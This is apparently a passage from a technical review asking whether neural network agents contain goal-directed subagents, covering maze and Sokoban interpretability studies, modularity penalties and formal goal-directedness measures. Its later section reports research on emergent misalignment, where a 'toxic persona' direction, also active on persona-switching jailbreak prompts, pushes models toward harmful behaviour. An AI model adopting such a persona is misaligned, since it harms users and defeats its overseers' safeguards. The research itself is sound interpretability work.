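The 11 channels must carry information that the policy uses besides the location of the cheese, perhaps about walls. If they carried only the cheese's location, the figure at the top left would be zero. Instead, it is higher than the figure for random channels, and about 70% of the disturbance remains when the cheese has not moved. Mini and colleagues call these results somewhat weaker than their hypothesis would predict. They suggest that they may have picked channels that strongly influence the actions for any reason, and that the average does not distinguish many trivial changes from a few decisive ones.

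#### Steering with one activation

In the most striking experiment, Mini and colleagues changed where the policy headed by editing its activations. They set the activation of channel 55 at one chosen place on the grid to a high value. The policy then often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The edit changed one of 32,768 activations and none of the weights.

They scored the method by how probable each step of the direct route to the chosen square is. For a route whose n steps have the probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, the score is the geometric mean

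(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n).

In mazes of 13 by 13 squares without cheese, editing channel 55 alone gave an average score of 0.647 over all squares, and editing all 11 channels gave 0.695. On a ten-step route, a constant 0.647 per step gives a 1.3% chance of walking straight to the square, compared with 2.6% for 0.695. Strengthening the edit to channel 55 did not raise its average to that of the 11-channel edit.

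Putting real cheese on the chosen square worked better than either edit, so the network must contain further mechanisms for finding cheese that Mini and colleagues did not locate. Both real cheese and the edits worked less well for squares far from the route to the top-right corner. Mini and colleagues describe the policy's goals as "redundant, distributed, and retargetable". The first two properties count against treating the 11 channels as a module. Several channels carry the same information, other parts of the network carry it too, and the channels also have other functions.

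#### Whether the corner has a part of its own

Mini and colleagues identified no channels or circuit for the top-right corner, but they found a way to strengthen the policy's tendency to go there. They took a maze, opened a path to a higher square at the extreme top right, and subtracted the activations for the original maze from those for the altered one. Adding this difference, the "top-right vector", to the activations made the policy more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it did not make the policy less likely to go there.

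They built a "cheese vector" in the same way, from the activations in a maze with and without cheese. Subtracting it made the policy much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect.

The cheese vector may provide half of a double dissociation between going to the cheese and going to the corner. The other half is missing because nothing Mini and colleagues tried removed the tendency to go to the corner. In the example they show, subtracting the cheese vector while adding the top-right vector produced both effects, which surprised them because the two changes could have interfered with each other. This is some evidence that the two influences are independent, but it comes from strengthening the tendency to go to the corner, not from removing it.

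It is also doubtful that the cheese vector acts on a goal. Subtracting it usually had the same effect as removing the cheese from the picture, though not in every maze. A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese lay within about two squares of its position in the first maze. A vector that weakened the policy's interest in cheese should work wherever the cheese is, but this one seems to remove the information that there is cheese at a particular spot. If the network has a part that seeks cheese, the vector removes that part's input and leaves the part itself intact.

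#### Preferences inferred from behaviour

Later work on similar agents has modelled their goals from their behaviour. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained maze agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. They then trained some of the agents further on a different object. They placed each agent in mazes with two objects, 276 pairs in all, and recorded which object it reached first. Training had never required the agents to choose between two such rewards.

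They asked whether the choices fit a single ranking. Each object gets a score, and the probability of choosing A over B should be

1/(1 + e^(−(score(A) − score(B)))).

If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, then A should beat C 88% of the time. For 24 objects, 24 scores replace 276 pairwise preferences. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the favourite in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, on average over the 108 agents trained with one object per maze.

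The rankings partly reflected the agents' history. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Features of the first goal kept their value after the second stage, even if the second goal did not share them. A feature common to both goals gained value, and the agent learned to care less about the second goal's new features.

If one ranking predicts nine out of ten choices made by an agent that trained first on diamonds and then on crosses, the behaviour gives little reason to assume that the agent contains two subagents, a diamond seeker and a cross seeker, with rankings of their own. The result doesn't rule them out, because a network with two such parts might still produce a fairly consistent ranking. Brown and Young explain the rankings by a handful of hidden variables that change during training. Their model predicts the choices well, but they do not look for those variables in the network.

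Behaviour is an even weaker guide for agents built on language models. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that behavioural experiments can identify an agent's goal in principle only under strong assumptions, such as that the agent pursues its goal optimally and generalises perfectly to new environments. Language model agents are unlikely to meet these conditions, so the study looks inside them for representations of the environment and of plans while they navigate.

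### A Sokoban player's plan

In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small grid. Boxes can be pushed but not pulled, so one push against a wall can make a level unsolvable. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues designed a network that plays the game well. It has three recurrent layers with 32 channels each, and it runs through them three times before every move. Each channel holds one activation per square of the grid. The training is model-free, meaning the network has no simulator in which to try out moves. Three studies have examined separately trained or shared copies of this network to find out whether it plans anyway.

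Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, define a plan as a sequence of future actions. They say that a network causally represents its plan if a simple classifier, called a probe, can read the future actions from the network's activations, and if editing the activations changes the actions accordingly. Their copy of the network has 1.29 million weights.

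One probe predicts the direction in which a box will next leave a given square. It was right more than 90% of the time for pushes up to 50 steps ahead. Taufeeque and colleagues then edited the activations to change the probe's prediction, and counted how often the agent followed the new direction. They did the same with probes for the agent's own movements, the next box and the next target. Accuracy in the table is an F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses and is 100 for a perfect probe.

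| What the probe predicts | Accuracy (F1) | Edits that worked, on average (%) | Edits that worked, best case (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction in which boxes move | 86.4 | 49.3 | 82.5 |
| Direction in which the agent moves | 72.3 | 7.1 | 20.7 |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5 | 15.1 |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6 | 13.2 |

In the best case, an edit counts as successful if any of the three alternative directions worked. Taufeeque and colleagues added this measure because the network often did not follow edits that would have pushed a box into an obvious dead end. The plan therefore consists mainly of box movements, which largely determine the agent's path.

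In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) tested whether the network could be made to carry out an inferior plan. They built levels with a short route and a long route to the same result, where the agent normally takes the short one. They added the probe's direction for "never" at squares on the short route, and the direction for the long route's first move where that route begins. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

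Edits meant to change the agent's path succeeded in 90% to 99% of levels, depending on the layer. Edits meant to change a box's path succeeded in 56%, 73% and 81% of levels in the three layers. Edits using random directions of the same size succeeded at most 34% of the time. Since an edit in any single layer could change the route, the plan is not confined to one layer.

#### Reading the plan without a probe

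Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found a simpler description by inspecting all 96 channels by hand. Many of the channels stand for a direction. For example, high activation of a "box right" channel at a square means that a box will leave that square to the right. Twenty channels describe the paths of boxes, ten describe the path of the agent, and 29 combine several directions. The researchers call these 59 the path channels. Of the other 37, eight mostly mark the locations of targets, eight indicate the next move, and 21 have no clear meaning.

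Editing the box and agent channels changed the agent's action 88% of the time. Editing the box channels alone changed it 86% of the time, slightly above the rate for the best probe. The probes had also given weight to channels that only correlated with the plan.

To test the division into path channels and others, they erased the information a group of channels carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute it from the current picture. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, and erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. Because the first group is larger, they also erased a random 37 of the path channels, which lowered the share by 41.3%.

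This shows that the network stores its plan mostly in the path channels, but the other channels may still matter. The targets appear in every picture, so the network can recompute a channel that marks them with almost no loss. The test also measures only one ability, solving levels, so it cannot show a double dissociation. Moreover, the path channels make up more than 60% of the channels, so they are most of the agent rather than a module inside it.

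#### How the network extends a plan

Because the plan is visible in single channels, Taufeeque and colleagues could read from the weights how the network builds it. The process has several steps:

1. Weights that respond to the picture activate the path channels next to boxes and targets. If a box lies on square 1 of a row and a target on square 4, the "box right" channel becomes active at square 1, where the first push starts, and at square 3, where the last one does.
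2. Other weights extend these pieces by one square at a time, forwards from the box and backwards from the target. Here both reach square 2, and the network has a plan of three pushes to the right.
3. A second set of extension weights lets a path turn. These are weaker than the weights for going straight, so a path normally turns only when it cannot continue.
4. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations. The extension weights carry these back along the path, which erases a route that leads nowhere and lets another take its place.
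5. Where two routes compete for the same square, each direction suppresses the others, and the one with the strongest activation wins.

Ablations support the last two steps. Taufeeque and colleagues collected cases in which a negative activation had erased a neighbouring part of a plan, then made that activation positive. The neighbouring part then survived in 85% of cases for channels that store distant moves and in 49% for channels that store near-future moves. In a level with two equally good routes, deleting the weights through which "down" and "right" suppress each other left both routes active.

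In the fifth step, the network chooses the direction with the strongest activation, and this rule predicts the outcome. Describing the channels as four subagents, each wanting to push the box its own way, adds nothing to the prediction. The weights for the four directions do the same job, and a direction that loses at one square is often chosen at the next.

Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more networks from different random starting weights, and these developed the same kinds of channels, with 28 to 36 planning channels each by an automatic count. The channels were more consistent than the parts found by decomposing the weights of language models, which varied considerably between runs. But all five networks share a design in which every channel is already a map of the board, and Taufeeque and colleagues examined no other game. They also cannot explain why moving the agent by one square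 sometimes changes which plan wins.

#### Whether planner, plan and goal come apart

In this network, the planner consists of weights that extend and prune paths, and the plan consists of activations in the path channels. Researchers can change the plan without changing the planner, as Bush and colleagues did when they made the agent take a longer route. The agent keeps its goal after such changes. In the edited levels, it still brought all the boxes to the targets. In the 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues, the agent usually found a better plan and followed it as soon as the researchers stopped forcing a bad one on it.

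Researchers can also adjust the planner without changing the destination. The network's planned paths fade as they grow, and on boards much larger than those used in training, they disappear before they connect. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that maintain the plan by 1.2, the network solved zigzag levels of up to 25 by 25 squares, compared with 15 by 15 before.

The goal is harder to isolate, because no single part holds the instruction to bring boxes to targets. Target locations start the backward paths and also help to stop a path from running past the target. The network's goal therefore lies partly in the weights that determine which objects in the picture start a path, and those weights feed the same channels as the rest of the planner. One experiment would be to write a false target into the channels that mark targets and see whether the agent pushes a box there,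 as the maze solver goes to false cheese. Taufeeque and colleagues score interventions on the channels for movement and for the next action, but not on those for targets. The weak effect of the "next target" probe in 2024 suggests that the choice of target is not stored in one easily edited place, though that probe also predicted poorly.

The network's tendency to choose short routes is even more closely tied to the planner. The network chooses whichever path connects first, and shorter paths usually connect sooner because the planner adds one square at a time. Taufeeque and colleagues gave the network a level with a 13-square route and a 7-square route. When they started the plan with two squares missing from each, the network chose the longer route, which one would not expect if it stored a lower value for longer routes to reflect the small penalty for each step. When three squares were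 missing from the long route and two from the short one, it chose the short one. Removing this tendency would require changing how the planner works.

Taufeeque and colleagues consider the network a mesa-optimiser, an AI system that has learned to pursue goals by internal reasoning. In 2024 they tentatively concluded that the network does not search, that is, generate several plans, estimate the value of each and choose the best. They found no representation of such values. In 2025 they argue that the strength of the path activations works somewhat like a value, because it passes positive and negative information along a path and determines which of the competing paths is chosen. The two-route experiment shows how much this value differs from the reward.

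Whichever description is right, it applies to the whole network. The planner applies the same weights at every square, so all four boxes share it, and nobody could delete it for one box and keep it for another. When the plans of two boxes cross the same square, the network keeps the later push in channels for distant moves until the earlier push is over. Sometimes the network works on one box, then a second, then the first again, which saves steps. Taufeeque and colleagues do not know what determines when it switches. If the boxes had competing subagents, the competition would show in the timing of these switches.

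### Modules that a training penalty produces

*Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, a 2025 paper by Anna Soligo, Pietro Ferraro and David Boyle, describes agents that, unlike the maze solver and the Sokoban player, were trained under pressure to be modular. They are much smaller, with two hidden layers of 32 units, and they receive the coordinates of objects relative to their own position instead of a picture. In one task, the agent has to reach the correct one of two keys on a 4 by 4 grid. In another, it has to reach a goal on a grid of the same size while three obstacles move around. The third task is a three-dimensional version of the second.

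The penalty treats the network as a diagram drawn on paper. Units in neighbouring layers are a distance d apart, between 1 for units directly opposite each other and √2 for units at opposite ends of their layers. A weight w adds

λ × log((d − 0.95) × |w| + 1)

to the training error, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1, a weight of 2 costs about 0.10 between opposite units and about 0.66 across the whole diagram. At regular intervals, the program also lets strongly connected units swap places within their layer if this lowers the cost, so that important connections become short. After removing the smallest weights, Soligo and colleagues continue the training without the penalty.

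#### Finding the modules

They detect modules with a modified version of the Louvain algorithm, a standard method that moves units between groups as long as this raises Q, the measure that Béna and Goodman used for their two halves. The algorithm chooses the number of groups itself. In layered networks, however, it tends to cut a module into pieces that span only one or two layers, and inputs that feed many units confuse it. Soligo and colleagues therefore leave out the inputs at first and then merge neighbouring groups as long as the sum of two scores rises. One score is isolation, the share of a module's connection strength that stays inside it:

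isolation = W_int/(W_int + W_ext).

The other is the agreement between these groups and groups that the same algorithm finds from correlations between activations.

Across the three tasks, isolation averaged 0.945 at a moderately strong penalty. By the measure Filan and colleagues used for image classifiers, a random step from inside such a module would leave it about 3% of the time, compared with 70% in their pruned digit networks. The modified algorithm scores better than the standard one on both measures, but it merges groups in order to raise them. The higher scores alone therefore don't show that its modules are more real, and interventions on the modules are better evidence.

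Modularity reduced performance. When modules first became visible, the average return (here, the share of successful episodes) was 11.4% lower in the obstacle task and 12.5% lower in its three-dimensional version, but only 0.8% lower in the key task. The penalty also removed about 90% or more of the weights.

#### One module per axis

Each module controlled movement along one axis. In the key task, one module controlled up and down and another controlled left and right, and in three dimensions a third controlled forward and back. Soligo and colleagues tested this by setting all of a module's weights to −50, which disables it. The next table shows the results for a key-task network with a strong penalty.

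| Module disabled | Moves up or down (%) | Moves left or right (%) | Successful episodes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0 | 49.0 | 94 |
| Up and down | 2.4 | 97.6 | 35 |
| Left and right | 97.1 | 3.0 | 39 |

The table shows that each module is needed for moves along its own axis, but not that the remaining module still works as well as before. The shares of the moves must add up to 100%, so suppressing one kind automatically increases the other, which makes the result look like a perfect double dissociation. In a network with a weaker penalty, which solved 99% of episodes, disabling the left-right module reduced left and right moves only from 50% to 28%.

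In the three-dimensional task, the agent failed in 23% of episodes when it was intact and in 47% to 60% when one of its three modules was missing. Soligo and colleagues argue that the remaining modules can still make decisions, because the share of actions that ended in failure did not rise in the obstacle tasks. That measure is misleading because an agent missing a module wanders for longer, which spreads each failure over more actions.

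The penalty can also reveal which inputs an agent relies on. In the video game Pong, where the paddle moves along a single axis, the method produced one module, with strong connections from the position of the opponent's paddle. The opponent in training always followed the ball, so its position was a good substitute for the ball's, but an agent that relied on it would do badly against another kind of opponent. Soligo and colleagues retrained the agent without that input, with little loss in performance.

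#### The target that both modules use

None of the modules corresponds to a goal. If the key task had produced one subagent per goal, a separate module would lead to each key, and the input that indicates the correct key would determine which module controls the agent. Instead, both axis modules use that input at every strength of the penalty, because the remaining distance along each axis depends on which key is correct. Disabling either module therefore impairs the pursuit of both keys and cannot make the agent give up only one of them.

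The penalty makes a division by axis likely. A vertical coordinate matters mainly for vertical moves, so a network that groups them needs few long connections. A module for each key would need both coordinates and all four moves, which means more connections and two copies of the same navigation skill. A penalty of this kind can produce modules with clear boundaries, but it favours fewer and shorter connections, which in these tasks means dividing the network by axis instead of by goal. In the obstacle tasks, which have only one goal, a strong penalty made the modules completely independent, and each controlled movement towards that goal along its own axis.

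## What a separable part needs in order to count as pursuing a goal

A part needs more than a boundary to count as a subagent, as the axis modules of the navigating agents show. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several further conditions. A part with a goal might have to reach the same end by different means when circumstances differ, or act differently if its actions had different effects. Or it might be enough that describing the part as an agent predicts its behaviour better than describing it as a mechanism. All three conditions have mathematical versions, but they were designed for whole systems. To apply them to part of a network, researchers have to decide what counts as the part's inputs, outputs and possible goals.

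### An agent built from subagents

Some agents consist of subagents because somebody built them that way. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, combine several learners, each with its own reward. For every available action, a learner estimates how much of its own reward it will collect from then on if the agent takes that action. This estimate is the action's Q-value. A central arbitrator adds up the learners' Q-values and takes the action with the largest sum,

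Q₁(a) + Q₂(a) + …

Russell and Zimdars prefer a design in which each learner reports a value for every action, and an arbitrator picks the action with the highest total, to one in which the learners only recommend actions. Suppose one learner values going left, straight on and right at 10, 8 and 0, and the other at 0, 8 and 10. If each recommended its favourite, the arbitrator would have to choose between left and right. Adding their values gives 10, 16 and 10, so the agent goes straight on, which is neither learner's favourite but suits both fairly well.

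The learners also have to estimate their values in the right way. *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) analyses an agent that can wait or go for one of two goals, where reaching either goal ends the episode. Suppose the first learner earns 1 for food, the second earns 0.8 for water, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.9. In the table, "own plan" means that each learner assumes it will choose all later actions itself, as in the Q-learning algorithm. "Actual plan" means that each learner bases its estimates on what the whole agent does, as in Sarsa.

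| Action | Food learner, own plan | Water learner, own plan | Sum | Food learner, actual plan | Water learner, actual plan | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.90 | 0.72 | 1.62 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Go for food | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Go for water | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

With Q-learning, both learners give waiting a high value, because each learner's estimate assumes that the agent will next take the action that learner values most. The agent therefore waits, faces the same summed values again, and never moves. Breaking ties at random would not help, because the summed values are not equal. With Sarsa, the water learner gives waiting a value of 0, because the agent will go for food next, and the agent takes the food at once. Russell and Zimdars report that Sarsa, unlike Q-learning, leads to the best policy for the agent as a whole.

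Each learner here has a boundary. It receives the situation, the agent's action and its own reward, and it outputs one number per action. We know its goal because the designer wrote its reward function. If someone deleted the water learner, the agent would still seek food.

How much a subagent's goal affects behavior, however, depends on the arbitrator. In *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, Simpkins and Isbell (2019) built a simulated rabbit with one module for finding food and another for avoiding a wolf, and chose its actions by adding the modules' values. Multiplying the wolf module's rewards by ten left its ranking of the actions unchanged, but its values then dominated the sums and the rabbit's overall score fell. When they replaced the addition with an arbitrator that learns which module should decide in which situation, such as the wolf module when the wolf is close, the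 rescaling no longer lowered the score. They also cite a proof that no way of combining modules' preferences over three or more actions can meet five reasonable requirements at once. Two of these are that rescaling a module's values should change nothing and that no module should always determine the choice.

Ordinary networks have no such labels, so anyone who suspects a subagent inside has to infer its goal from what the part does.

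### Reaching the same end in different circumstances

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how well a goal predicts a system's choices. In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row of squares, and a piece of cheese lies to its left or right with equal probability. They assume that the mouse is trying to get the cheese, and that it chooses action d in situation s with a probability proportional to

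exp(β × value of d in s).

With β = 0 the choice is random, and with a large β the mouse almost always picks the better action. They find the β that best fits the mouse's actual behaviour and compare its predictions with guessing. If there are n actions, the score for a single decision is

average log probability of the actual choices − log(1/n).

A mouse that always runs to the cheese scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, the maximum when there are two actions. A mouse that runs to the cheese 80% of the time scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19, and one that moves at random scores 0.

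Whether the score reflects varied behaviour depends on the test. A mouse that runs right wherever the cheese is scores 0 in this example, because it reaches the cheese only half the time. If the cheese were always on the right, the same mouse would score 0.69. A part of a network that always produces the same output could therefore look strongly goal-directed if researchers tested it in only one kind of situation. Reaching an easy goal is also weak evidence of goal-directedness. When MacDermott and colleagues trained agents to reach a goal region beside a cliff, enlarging the region from one square to four lowered the score, because more policies would then succeed by accident.

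If the method were applied to part of a network, the decision would be the activations the part sends to other parts, and the situation would be the activations it receives. The method requires running other policies in the same environment, which researchers can do by replacing the part's output and letting the rest of the network continue. It also assumes a finite number of options, so someone would have to sort the activations into categories, and the score depends on how fine the categories are.

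Choosing the target is harder. Any system whose behaviour is fixed gets the top score for the goal of doing exactly what it does, so the part's own output cannot be the target. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if a set of variables screens off a decision from an outcome, the decision scores at least as high for those variables as for the outcome. Part of a network can affect the world only through the network's later layers, so it will score at least as high for the activations in those layers, taken together with the situation, as for anything that happens in the world. A high score for a distant outcome is therefore much stronger evidence that the part is pursuing a goal than a high score for a nearby target.

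MacDermott and colleagues plan to apply their measure to networks by letting the goal depend on the network's internal activations. The decisions would still be those of the whole network, so this could help researchers find out what goal a network has, but not whether one of its parts has a goal.

### Acting differently if actions had different effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. In the paper's example, a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe has the right effect, but it is not an agent because it would not grow if the pipe were wider. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts this definition under the name "functional agency", which leaves open whether the system has conscious experience.

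In their example, a mouse on ice chooses to go left or right. A quarter of the time it slips and ends up on the side it didn't choose. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right yields the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30. If the mouse slipped three quarters of the time, these probabilities would swap, and a mouse that knew this would go left to end up on the right.

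Kenton and colleagues turn this into a procedure for finding agents:

1. Treat the rule behind each variable as something one can change. Here the rules are the mouse's way of choosing, the slipperiness of the ice and the location of the cheese.
2. Change one rule, hold the others fixed, and see which rule adapts.
3. Check whether the adaptation serves a purpose. If the mouse's way of choosing responds to the cheese's location, it should stop doing so once its choices no longer affect anything.
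4. Check which variable matters for its own sake. If the mouse's position had no effect on whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop adapting to the ice, so it cares about its position only as a means.
5. Assign decisions that serve a common aim to the same agent.

Under certain assumptions, such as that every agent responds optimally to each change, they prove that this procedure identifies the agents correctly.

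A trained network with frozen weights usually fails Kenton and colleagues' test, because it would behave as before if someone changed what its actions do. They therefore say that the agent is normally the policy together with the process that trained it, since training in the changed environment would have produced a different policy. The test is awkward to apply to a part of a network. The part's policy is how it turns incoming activations into outgoing ones, and changing what its actions do means changing how later layers respond. The part fails if the network isn't trained further, because its weights stay the same. Further training would change almost any part that affects the output, including a grammar module, so nearly all of them would pass. But they would all be adapting to the same training objective, so Kenton and colleagues' procedure would count them as a single agent.

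In a common form of reinforcement learning, a critic estimates the reward that each action will bring, and an actor picks the action with the highest estimate. Kenton and colleagues treat the actor as trying to maximise the critic's estimate and the critic as trying to make its estimates accurate. Because these are two objectives, their procedure identifies two agents. If one leaves out the variables that connect the actor and critic, the same system is a single agent that pursues reward. They consider this description accurate too, though less detailed.

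The critic also makes the earlier example of subagents slightly less clear. Like a critic, a learner in Q-decomposition is trained to estimate its reward correctly, and training doesn't reward it for exaggerating its values to sway the arbitrator. Strictly speaking, the food learner estimates how good each action is for getting food, and it pursues food only together with an arbitrator that acts on those estimates.

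A test that does not change the weights may be more useful for language models. Researchers could state in the prompt that an action now has the opposite effect, then check whether the suspected part changes its output as its supposed goal requires. The rest of the network might do the adapting, so they would also have to run the test with the part's activations held at their old values.

### Predicting better as an agent than as a mechanism

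The most direct formal version of Dennett's intentional stance comes from Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*. They compare two descriptions of a system. As a device, it maps inputs to outputs by some rule. As an agent, it chooses outputs that serve some goal in its environment, apart from occasional mistakes. Let D be the probability that the device descriptions together give to the observed behaviour, and G the probability that the agent descriptions give to it. If neither kind is favoured in advance, the probability that the system is an agent is

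G/(G + D).

The test used a triangle that moves around a grid containing four coloured balloons. The device descriptions could use only the triangle's last move and what was in front of it. The agent descriptions had four possible goals, one for each balloon. The table shows how surprising each path was, measured as the negative logarithm of its probability, so lower numbers mean better predictions.

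| Path | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| To a balloon by a long detour | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Towards one balloon, then to another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 |

For the path straight to a balloon, the difference of 6.85 makes the agent description about 940 times as probable as the device description. For the wall-following path, the rule "turn when there is a wall in front" predicts the triangle's movement far better than any of the four goals. The comparison is useful in cases like this, where one might otherwise say that the triangle wants to avoid walls.

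For the path towards two balloons, the figure of 30.3 comes from a version in which the agent can occasionally switch goals. Without switching, the agent description scores 92.1, which is worse than the device description. So a system that heads first for one thing and then for another can be a single agent whose goal changes, rather than two subagents.

Orseau and colleagues also apply their method to the policy network of the Go program AlphaGo, which picks moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be mostly a long list of weights, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short, so the method strongly favours taking the intentional stance towards it. Kenton and colleagues' criterion would normally not count the same network as an agent if its weights were frozen. They object that Orseau's method considers only what a system actually does, so it may count a system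 as an agent when its behaviour is good by accident, like the rock in the pipe. They add that the method gives little evidence either way when a system has only a few possible behaviours, because none of them takes long to describe.

Orseau and colleagues assume a clearly identified system with a sequence of inputs and outputs. A module with a known boundary fits this assumption, since its inputs and outputs would be the activations that cross the boundary at each token or time step. Describing the module as an agent would also require a model of its environment, which is the rest of the network and the world beyond it. To predict an activation, one would have to work out which one would best serve the goal after all later layers had processed it. For a small module, the mechanical description is short and will probably be better than the agent description.

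The result also depends on which device descriptions one allows. The triangle's device descriptions had no access to the map, so they could not include "take the shortest route to the magenta balloon". If they had included it, the agent description would have lost most of its advantage. In the most general version, any computer program counts as a device. Some of these programs compute what an agent would do, which limits how much better the agent description can be. Orseau and colleagues accept that the answer depends on the observer's background knowledge.

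Another approach is to examine a system's internal states instead of its behaviour. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), Martin Biehl and Nathaniel Virgo ask whether the states can be consistently interpreted as beliefs about a hidden environment, and the outputs as good actions given those beliefs. This test suits parts of a network because it doesn't depend on how they came about. But the environment exists only in the interpretation. Even a machine without outputs can have a consistent interpretation in which its states influence the world, so a part could pass the test without influencing anything.

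### Four cases

A thermostat is the standard borderline case. Orseau and colleagues treat it as one because "heat when the room is too cold" and "keep the room at the set temperature" are about equally simple and predict the same things. Kenton and colleagues imagine replacing the heater with a cooler. The thermostat would still switch the device on when the room was cold, making the room colder, so by their account it is not an agent. The thermostat together with its designers is an agent, because the designers would have built it differently for a cooler. MacDermott and colleagues' score is the same for both devices in a simple model where switching on moves the temperature one way and switching off moves it the other. The thermostat gets the maximum score with the heater and also with the cooler, even though it then makes the wrong choice every time, because reliably avoiding a goal counts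 as much as pursuing it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such a system a negative score instead.

A language module is easier to judge. Suppose the language neurons that Han and colleagues found formed a module that worked out the structure of each sentence. If researchers reversed how the later layers read its output, the module would keep producing the same output even though the text became ungrammatical. As with Fodor's parser, crediting it with a goal would not improve predictions. However, the module would probably score well on MacDermott and colleagues' measure, since its outputs make grammatical text much more likely than random outputs would. Their measure compares goal-based predictions with chance rather than with predictions based on a mechanism, so a high score does not distinguish a subagent from a part that does its job well.

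Mini and colleagues could steer the maze solver toward a chosen square by editing the channels that track the cheese, so these channels influence the agent's route. Suppose someone now puts a wall across the usual route without moving the cheese. If the channels pursued the cheese, their output would have to change to send the agent around the wall. If they only encode the cheese's location, their output should stay the same, and other parts of the network would have to find the new route. The editing experiments fit the second description, because the edits change the target location that the policy acts on, much as moving the cheese does.

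A **persona direction** in a language model looks more like a subagent, because it affects the character of everything the model writes. Researchers found such directions while studying emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow harmful task makes it behave harmfully in unrelated areas. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) searched for the cause with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activations into many directions, only a few of which are active at a time. The direction that pushed the original model most strongly towards misalignment was active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on prompts that try to get around a model's safeguards by changing the assistant's persona. The paper calls it the "toxic persona" direction and takes it to represent a simulated character with consistent traits rather than a single trait.

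Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found related directions in four models with public weights. Strengthening one direction made well-behaved models misaligned in up to 62% of cases, and adjusting single directions in misaligned models brought their rates of misalignment back close to normal. The researchers searched a million web documents for the text behind these directions and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency.

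These experiments show that the direction influences what the model does, but they do not test whether it has a goal. Both the increase and the decrease are consistent with the direction acting as a switch. Its activation at each token is one number, measuring how strongly a fixed pattern is present, so a goal would have to show in how that number changes. Suppose a filter blocked one kind of harmful reply. If the direction pursued harm, its activation should change in whatever way makes another kind of harmful reply likely. If it tracks whether the text calls for a villain, its activation should depend on the text and not on which replies the filter blocks.

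The simulated character may well have goals in the sense of the intentional stance. Knowing what the toxic persona wants may help to predict a model's next reply, just as knowing what a villain wants helps a reader predict the next page of a novel. But writing the character's replies takes the whole network, with its knowledge of language and people. The goals belong to the character that the network produces while the direction is active. Removing the direction would remove the instruction to play that character, but the ability to play it would remain in the rest of the network.

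### Subagents as probability distributions

One can also define subagents without referring to parts of the network. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026) represent each agent i as a probability distribution Pᵢ over outcomes, such as the next token in a text. The agent values outcome o at log Pᵢ(o), so it favours the outcomes it considers more probable. They chose this measure because language models are trained to give the actual next token a high log probability.

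Subagents P₁, …, Pₙ with weights β₁, …, βₙ that add up to 1 combine by logarithmic pooling:

P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The alternative, linear pooling, takes the weighted average of the probabilities, which amounts to letting a randomly chosen subagent decide each time. A subagent gains from joining the pool if the pool's choices are worth more to it, on average, than its own choices would be:

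gain of subagent i = average of log Pᵢ under P − average of log Pᵢ under Pᵢ.

Lee and colleagues ask when every subagent can gain at once, which they call strict unanimity. This is impossible with two outcomes. Suppose the subagents give outcome A different probabilities. The pool's probability for A lies between them. Because this is lower than the higher subagent probability, the subagent with that probability gains only if it prefers the other outcome, which means its own probability for A is below one half. The subagent with the lower probability gains only if its probability for A is above one half. These conditions cannot both hold, because the first subagent's probability is higher.

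With three or more outcomes, strict unanimity is possible under logarithmic pooling. Here is an example with equal weights:

| | Outcome A | Outcome B | Outcome C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subagent 1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Subagent 2 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.9375 | 0.03125 | 0.03125 |
| Linear pool | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The subagents agree on A and disagree about the rest. Logarithmic pooling multiplies their probabilities, which makes the outcomes they disagree about less likely and A more likely. Each subagent gains 0.04 from this pool but loses 0.09 from the linear one. Lee and colleagues prove that linear pooling never lets some subagents gain without making another lose. Even logarithmic pooling cannot always benefit every subagent, because some sets of subagents are incompatible whatever their weights. When a subagent does gain from the pool, the smaller subagents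 that make it up need not gain.

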